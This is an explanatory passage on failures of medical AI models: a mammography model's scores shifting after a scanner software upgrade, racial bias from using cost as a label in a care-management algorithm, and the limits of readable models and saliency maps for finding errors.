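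Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four makers' mammography machines. One maker was Hologic, which made all five machines in Grampian, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the newer Hologic model used there. Machines differ in how they render the same breast. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* compares images from the same four makers and describes Hologic's as emphasising sharp features the most.

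The study covered 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Kheiron ran the software, Mia, without seeing the diagnoses, and academic researchers compared its scores with the women's outcomes. The AUROC was 0.95, a high score. At the manufacturer's threshold, however, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

Kheiron then used part of the Grampian data to calculate a local threshold, 0.2938. With this threshold, the monthly recall rate still jumped partway through the study on four of the five machines, at a different date on each. The researchers checked the image headers, which record how the machine made each image, and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

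| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader, sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader, specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

This is strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause. Mia did not change during the study. If the women coming for screening had become less healthy, the human readers should have recalled more of them too. There is also no obvious reason why the women screened on each machine would have become less healthy just as its software changed.

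### How an upgrade moves scores past a threshold

A mammography machine's software processes the raw X-ray measurements before displaying them, adjusting things like contrast and sharpness to make the picture easier to read. A radiologist can get used to a slightly crisper picture, but a neural network calculates its score from the pixel values, so a change in processing can raise or lower nearly everyone's score. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift. The Aberdeen researchers did not identify which of the changes in version 1.8 affected Mia.

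A simplified example shows how much a small shift in scores can matter. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of women with cancer follow a curve of the same shape with an average 2.33 higher. The AUROC is then 0.95, and a threshold 1.28 above the healthy average flags 10% of healthy women and 85% of women with cancer. Now suppose an upgrade moves every score by the same amount and the threshold stays where it was.

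| Change in every score | Healthy women flagged | Women with cancer flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 85% | 0.95 |
| Up by 0.75 | 30% | 96% | 0.95 |
| Down by 0.75 | 2% | 62% | 0.95 |

The AUROC stays the same because the model still ranks the women in the same order. An upward shift like the one in Scotland would triple the number of false alarms, and staff would probably notice within weeks. A downward shift is more dangerous because the model would miss 38% of the cancers instead of 15%, while flagging fewer healthy women, which might look like an improvement.

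### What recalibration restored

Recalibrating a threshold means choosing a new one to suit the scores the model gives locally. Kheiron calculated one threshold for images made before the upgrade (0.2712) and another for images made after it (0.4319). The researchers tested both on 45,444 women, 303 of whom had cancers that routine screening had found.

| | Manufacturer's threshold | Recalibrated thresholds | First human reader |
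|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| PPV | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

With recalibration, Mia would have recalled 16,033 fewer women but missed 21 more cancers. It still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, and more than the 9% that British standards allow for double reading. Its higher sensitivity could have been due to chance. The researchers thought Mia would work best combined with human readers, as Kheiron itself recommended.

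With the new thresholds, Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers found between one screening round and the next. The human readers had missed all of them. Not all 47 are evidence of skill, because a program that recalled 13% of women at random would have flagged about 18 of the 138. In 15 of the 47, the clinical team could see no lesion on the original mammogram even when they knew that a cancer had followed.

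A new threshold can fix a model only if the model still ranks patients well, which the first version of Epic's sepsis model did not do at Michigan. Recalibration also needs a lot of data. Kheiron used 200 confirmed cancers to set the first local threshold, and at Grampian's detection rate a service has to screen about 25,000 women to find that many. The data from after the upgrade included so few cancers that the researchers had to supply 35 more. They expected that many screening centres would struggle to do the same.

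Systems other than Mia have had the same problem outside Scotland. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Despite these results, when the researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care, its scores had shifted and it needed a new threshold.

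### Monitoring a model before the diagnoses arrive

A screening service learns about false alarms fairly soon, because recalled women have further tests. It learns about missed cancers much later. If the service wrongly clears a woman, she may not find out until she develops symptoms or has her next screening, which in Britain is usually three years later. Sensitivity could therefore fall in the month after an upgrade, and the drop might not be visible in the figures for years.

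Even then, the number of cancers is small. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month trial in Birmingham in which Mia ran silently beside the usual readers. In that time, the service diagnosed 78 cancers among the women it recalled. If a model's sensitivity for such cancers fell from 85% to 80%, it would miss about 16 of the 78 instead of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

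A hospital can monitor the images going into the model without waiting for diagnoses. It can record each machine's software version, the average brightness and sharpness of the images, and the share that the model rejects. In Thailand, the rejection rate would have shown the lighting problem on the first day. In Scotland, the software version in the image headers explained the jump in recalls.

However, information about the equipment is an imperfect guide to how the model will behave. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined image headers from 498 machines, most of those in the British screening programme, and found a wide range of software versions, processing settings and radiation doses. The audit did not measure how much these differences altered the images or the output of any AI system. If staff investigated every difference, they would probably spend much of their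 time on harmless ones. A training set may also contain few images from a given software version. In the collection described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, the two versions from the Scottish study make up only 1.8% and 2.5% of the examinations.

A hospital can also compare the distribution of the model's scores from month to month. This is a more direct check because it can pick up any change in the images that affects the output, including changes nobody recorded. It works less well in screening, where nearly all the scores belong to healthy women. Of 10,000 women in Grampian, about 80 had a cancer that screening found. An upgrade could make the model useless by lowering only those 80 women's scores, and the distribution would look almost the same.

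The alert rate, here the share of women the model would recall, is the easiest figure to track. A jump from about 10% to 30% is obvious within days at a busy clinic. A smaller change is harder to interpret. Before the upgrade, Mia's monthly rate varied between 8.3% and 13.2%, so an alarm set at 12% would have gone off when nothing was wrong. The rate can also rise for a good reason, such as a clinic starting to see older women, who are more likely to have breast cancer.

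Comparing the model with human readers helps to distinguish between these explanations. In Scotland, the first reader's recall rate barely changed while Mia's tripled, which suggested that the cause was a change in the images rather than in the women screened. This check works only if someone reads the same mammograms without seeing the model's output. A hospital that adopts AI to save its radiologists time may be reluctant to keep paying for those readings, but it could have a radiologist independently read a random sample.

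### The randomised trial in Sweden

The best evidence for AI in breast screening comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported when its final results appeared in early 2026. In earlier results, from 2025, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and cut reading workload by 44%, without more false positives.

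*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports follow-up results from a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software's output determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and also helped them find suspicious areas.

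| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support led to many more interval cancers. The researchers had set a limit in advance: the rate could be at most 20% higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI group narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved, but the trial did not show a reduction, because the interval also includes an increase.

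The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p=0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 80 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (roughly 340 versus 260), while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many were of each kind.

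Even on a cautious reading, MASAI is good evidence that AI can do part of the work of screening without making it noticeably less safe. This is compatible with the Scottish findings, because the two studies used AI differently. Mia's recall rates in Scotland come from software reading alone. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. If an upgrade had raised the software's scores in that trial, the likely result would have been more double reading, not thousands of unnecessary recalls. A fall in the scores would have been more worrying, because more women with cancer would have had their mammograms read by only one radiologist.

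The MASAI trial used version 1.7.0 of the AI product Transpara, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. It enrolled its last women in December 2022. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that makers of commercial mammography models update them regularly. A clinic that adopts AI because of MASAI may therefore run a later version of the model on machines with later software, and it would need to check the model's threshold on its own mammograms before using it.

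## A care-management algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness

Changing the threshold cannot fix a model that ranks patients by the wrong quantity. Large health systems and insurers in the United States used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, and it ranked them by the predicted cost of their treatment. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

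The algorithm helped choose people for care-management programmes, which offer patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals try to reserve them for the patients who will benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that organisations apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

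Obermeyer's team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and records of the patients' later health, which outside researchers can rarely get for a commercial product. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

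### Equal scores and unequal illness

The researchers checked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. If the score measures need fairly, then at every score R,

average illness of Black patients with score R = average illness of White patients with score R.

The researchers measured illness mainly by counting active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. A count does not reflect severity, so they also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. The researchers estimated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

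The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and stopped when the next two candidates were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so they were overrepresented even at the original 17.7%. A hospital that checked only whether it selected Black patients in proportion to their numbers would have found no problem.

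### How an accurate forecast understated need

The bias arose in four steps:

1. The developer needed something to predict. No record contains a single measure of a patient's health needs, so it used a proxy label, total medical spending in the following year. Sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes were partly meant to save money, so this was a reasonable choice.
2. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. The gap averaged $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions.
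3. The algorithm learned to forecast spending, including this gap. Leaving out race did not prevent that, probably because a patient's past bills and procedures already reflect how much care the patient tends to receive.
4. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, and the hospital used the score to decide whom to help.

Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, the difficulty of leaving work or children, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Their data can't separate these causes. However, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits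 and dialysis, which suggests that some were getting treatment late.

A hypothetical example shows how a programme can predict costs accurately and still select the wrong patients. Patients A and B each have four chronic conditions of the same severity. Patient A lives near a hospital and sees specialists regularly. Patient B can't easily take time off work and misses many appointments. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $15,000.

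| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Spending per condition | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Predicted cost | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Actual cost | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Error in the forecast | $0 | $0 |
| Accepted | Yes | No |

Only one of the two equally ill patients gets help, even though both cost forecasts are perfect. Someone with A's access to care would reach the threshold with three conditions, while someone with B's access would need five. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared patients with equal scores.

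### Why the usual tests passed it

The usual accuracy tests compared the algorithm's predictions with patients' actual costs, and by that standard it did well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. The Society of Actuaries had also judged ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

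To find the problem, testers needed to compare the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of health. They would have missed it in an external validation that also used cost as the label. They would also have missed it if they had split the results by race but still compared predicted costs with actual costs.

The care-management algorithm predicted cost well, but cost was a poor measure of need. More data or a better model would have improved the cost forecasts but still given equally ill patients unequal scores. This fault differs from a shortcut, such as a pneumonia detector recognising the hospital. The detector has the right target but relies on the wrong evidence, so its predictions fail where hospital and disease are no longer correlated.

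Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole result, but a hospital could not have relied on their review to make the selection fair.

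### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without using race as an input, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest in a held-out test.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
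|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the model's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. This group accounted for less of the total spending than the original model's group but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which a care-management programme has a better chance of reducing.

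The 26.7% is also a more realistic guide to what relabelling could achieve than the 46.5% from the earlier simulation. That simulation used patients' illnesses in the year the score was supposed to predict, and hospitals don't have this information when they select patients.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which they do not name. The developer repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

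A developer has little reason to confirm a fault in its own product, so the national replication is strong evidence that the bias was not limited to one hospital. The 84% improvement should be treated with more caution, because the new label probably included the same kind of illness measure that the teams used to judge it, which made a large improvement likely. The figure also comes from an experimental version. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the developer to include the change in a future release, and they did not yet have results on whether patients got more help.

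The new labels are still proxies. A chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so a count of conditions may also understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Hospitals also assume that a programme helps the sickest patients most. That is not necessarily true, and these experiments did not test it.

### Looking for bad proxies in other models

Developers can check whether a label is suitable before they train a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022), written with models of hospital readmission in mind, includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are signs that a person uses a lot of health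 care. A model that relies on them may work less well for people who use little care.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the care-management case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected. An input that improves the forecast of cost, the proxy, can worsen the selection. Suppose an early version of the model in the constructed example used only the two patients' illnesses and predicted $16,000 for both, so that both qualified. If the developer then added travel time to the hospital, the forecasts could move closer to $20,000 and $12,000. The model would do better on an accuracy test based on cost, but patient B would no longer qualify.

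A more recent method, AEquity, is meant to find biased labels with fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested it on three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, split equally between Black and White patients. The study reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. This could let smaller hospitals run such checks. But the test used public data and a bias that researchers had already found, so it is weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown bias in a product in use at hospitals.

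### American rules on discrimination by care algorithms

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm McDermott's guide, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, explains that the term includes tools that assess health, recommend care or determine eligibility, but not those for scheduling or staffing. The rule probably covers an algorithm that selects patients for care management.

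AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* generally bans discrimination through such tools. It also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. HHS notes in a letter that the rule does not prescribe particular steps.

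This duty is poorly suited to catching label bias because it depends on a tool's inputs. The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it, but the inputs would have given the hospital no reason to look at race. A similar tool that didn't use age or sex might not be covered by the duty, although the general ban would still apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) made the related criticism that the rule did not directly address implicit bias.

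The provisions on care algorithms remain in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), but the ruling did not affect the section on decision support tools.

In a separate change in July 2026, HHS made bias of this kind harder to challenge by ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. The Department of Justice (2025) had already changed its own Title VI rules the previous December.

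The care-management algorithm is a clear case of disparate impact without apparent intent. The developer had excluded race and had a plausible reason to predict cost, so the disparity alone would be weak evidence of deliberate discrimination. Patients could not have sued for disparate impact under Title VI even before HHS removed the disparate impact provisions from its regulations. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court ruled out such private claims in 2001, which left enforcement to the government.

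LeadingAge also notes that the HHS change applies only to Title VI. *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, an opinion piece from the Milbank Memorial Fund, describes Section 1557 as another law built on the disparate-impact model. If that is right, Section 1557 could still cover the algorithm. But Section 1557 incorporates older civil rights laws, including Title IX and Title VI, and the Mississippi court limited its protection against sex discrimination by reading Title IX narrowly. A court could limit its protection against racial discrimination in the same way, by reading Title VI narrowly.

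HHS argues that liability for unequal effects goes beyond the statute and encourages hospitals to make decisions by race to improve their statistics. The National Health Law Program objected in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule* that the Justice Department's version would make discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify, prevent and remedy. The fix that Obermeyer's team tested largely avoids HHS's concern about decisions by race, because the relabelled models selected patients by predicted illness and did not use race as an input. But the researchers needed data on patients' race to discover the bias and to check that the new label had reduced it.

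## Explanations that did not reveal the error

Obermeyer's team found the fault in the care-management algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' health. Researchers can also look for faults by examining how a model reaches its answers. This worked in a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's models contained a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, which is the opposite of what a doctor would expect.

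Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

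Suppose asthma patients with pneumonia have a 5% risk of dying if they are treated in intensive care and a 20% risk if they are sent home. Every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, so the model learns a risk of 5%. The asthma patients in the held-out test set also went to intensive care, and 5% of them died, so the test confirms the prediction. External validation would also confirm it at hospitals that treat asthma patients as carefully. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, four times as many of its asthma patients will die.

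The hospital needed to know how often patients would die without the treatment they received, but the records showed how often they died with it. Death was still the right outcome to predict, unlike cost in the care-management algorithm.

### How a readable model exposed the asthma pattern

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers found the asthma rule in a less accurate system whose rules people could read, and they assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data.

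A neural network has no single rule or weight for asthma. It combines asthma with age, blood tests and other inputs through many layers of weights, so nobody can tell from the weights what asthma contributes. An investigator could change "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk fell, much as Winkler's team added ink to moles, but would first have to think of running that test.

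The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks might have learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing its single weight for asthma.

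Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which calculates the probability of death p from

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid showing the same for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 inputs and ten pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. A body temperature above 41.5°C, for instance, added at least one point to the sum. For a patient with an otherwise average risk of about 10%, one point raises the risk to about 23%.

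The readable model lost no accuracy on this dataset. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods.

It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, and its graphs showed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, did better because they were treated earlier and more intensively. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work, suggests that the 1990s neural network had probably learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease too. Reading the rule-based system had exposed one fault in the data, but nobody noticed these others at the time because the system had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

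A doctor can repair the new model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the model's predictions overall. The repair may be incomplete, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate inputs that often accompany asthma, and their graphs may contain part of the same pattern.

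Finding an error in a readable model also requires knowing what to expect. The graph shows that asthma is associated with lower risk, but not why, and whether this association is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as suitable for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under normal care, but not for decisions about treatment.

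A model's size also limits how well people can inspect it. The same team built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 graphs, far too many for anyone to check carefully, so they showed the six graphs that contributed most to an individual patient's risk. This helps explain one prediction, but a harmful pattern that affects a small group could easily go unnoticed.

### How a saliency map is made

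Hospital records suit this approach because each input means something to a doctor. The inputs to an X-ray model are pixels, and a graph of risk against one pixel's brightness would be useless. Developers of image models usually train an opaque network and then produce a saliency map for each image.

Let S be the network's score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the score at every pixel:

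Eᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ.

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If an image had only two pixels and the score was 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the gradients would be 3 and 0.1, and the first pixel would stand out on a map of the gradients. A neural network calculates its score in a more complicated way, so the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to that particular image.

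Maps of individual pixels tend to be speckled and hard to read. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), uses the network's last convolutional layer. By that stage, the network has turned the image into a set of coarse grids called feature maps (A¹, A² and so on), each of which shows where the network has detected a certain pattern.

1. For each feature map Aᵏ, the software averages the gradient of the score over all Z cells of the grid: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ. A large αₖ means that more of pattern k would raise the score.
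2. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them together and replaces negative values with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The result highlights places that count towards the diagnosis.
3. It enlarges L to the size of the original image and lays it over the X-ray in colour, as described in *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*.

Grad-CAM usually builds its map from a network's last convolutional layer, which often has only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 2% of the image. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image produces the smooth blobs on the map, which should not be mistaken for the outline of a lesion.

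### Why a highlighted region is not a reason

A saliency map gives one number for each place in the image. The map looks the same whether the network responded to cloudy tissue there, a tube, the sharpness of the image or the density of the bones.

Grad-CAM loses this information in step 2, when it computes the sum. Suppose two networks each have two feature maps, one for cloudy tissue and one for chest drains. In one X-ray, both patterns appear in the same cell with a strength of 1.

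| | Weight on cloudy tissue | Weight on chest drain | Value on the Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Network B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Network A relies mostly on a sign of disease and network B mostly on a shortcut, but their maps are identical. A radiologist who saw the lung highlighted would probably assume that both networks had detected the cloudy tissue, because that is what a radiologist would look for.

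Developers still offer this kind of agreement as reassurance. In *PulmoX-Net*, which describes a recent chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed Grad-CAM maps for 100 correctly classified images. They judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and gave the maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. A network that detected chest drains would also have passed the first check, since the drains are in the chest. The clinicians noticed attention to artefacts in 9% of the maps, so some of the correct classifications may have been errors by Liu and colleagues' definition.

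### Testing whether the maps depend on the model

A saliency map can also fail in a more basic way, by showing the same thing whatever the network has learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, until nothing the networks had learned was left. A map that explains the network should change completely during this process.

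Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Their maps of a bird still showed a crisp bird after the network could no longer recognise one. The researchers found these maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

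Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, gave mixed results. Randomising the network changed which pixels counted for and against the answer, so the numbers no longer matched those from the original network, but a viewer could still see the bird.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but the maps produced by guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. A map that would look the same if the network had been trained on CT scans with random diagnoses cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

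*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the 2018 result depends on the task. In a photograph of a single bird, a good map and an edge detector will both show the bird. When the test images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Its failure in 2018 may therefore be weaker evidence against the method than it seemed. This does not affect the wider warning that people can't judge a map by how sensible it looks.

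These experiments used everyday photographs and pictures of digits and clothing. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight kinds of map on chest X-rays, using 10,675 images for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. They first measured how well the maps found the disease, treating each pixel as a prediction that the disease was there and comparing it with the true location given in radiology datasets. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a map that highlights all of the diseased area and nothing else.

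| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average location in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is a single picture of where the disease tends to be, used for every patient. Only XRAI clearly beat it. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) reached a similar conclusion. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods tested, but every method did worse than radiologists.

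These scores are a good reason not to use saliency maps to find disease, but they are a poor test of whether the maps explain the network. If a network detects pneumothorax from the presence of a chest drain, an accurate map highlights the drain and gets a low score.

The randomisation test is more relevant to that question. Five of the eight methods failed it on the pneumothorax images and two failed it on the pneumonia images. XRAI, the best at locating disease, failed on both. Grad-CAM passed on both, as did guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if randomising the network changed its map as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this may have been an easy standard.

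They also trained the same type of network twice, starting from different random weights, and compared the maps on a scale where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained to outline the disease. Some disagreement is legitimate, because two classifiers can reach the same answer in different ways. But a doctor would reasonably wonder how to interpret an explanation that changes when the developer retrains the model on the same data.

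### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Even a faithful map helps only if the investigator recognises the fault it shows. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built faulty models to measure this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image from children before puberty, so a model could identify that stage from the tag alone. In other versions, they replaced the tag with a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background.

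The researchers confirmed each fault by adding the cue to images that the model had placed in another class. They counted a model as faulty if it reclassified more than 85% of these images into the cue's class, and as sound if it reclassified fewer than 10%. They therefore knew what a correct explanation should show, which nobody knows for an ordinary medical model.

The table compares pairs of maps for the hospital tag, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The researchers regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

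| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

As the first row shows, someone who suspects the tag and examines tagged images will see it highlighted. But in the second row, the tag is also highlighted, only somewhat less, for a model that ignores it. An investigator without a sound model for comparison could easily raise a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

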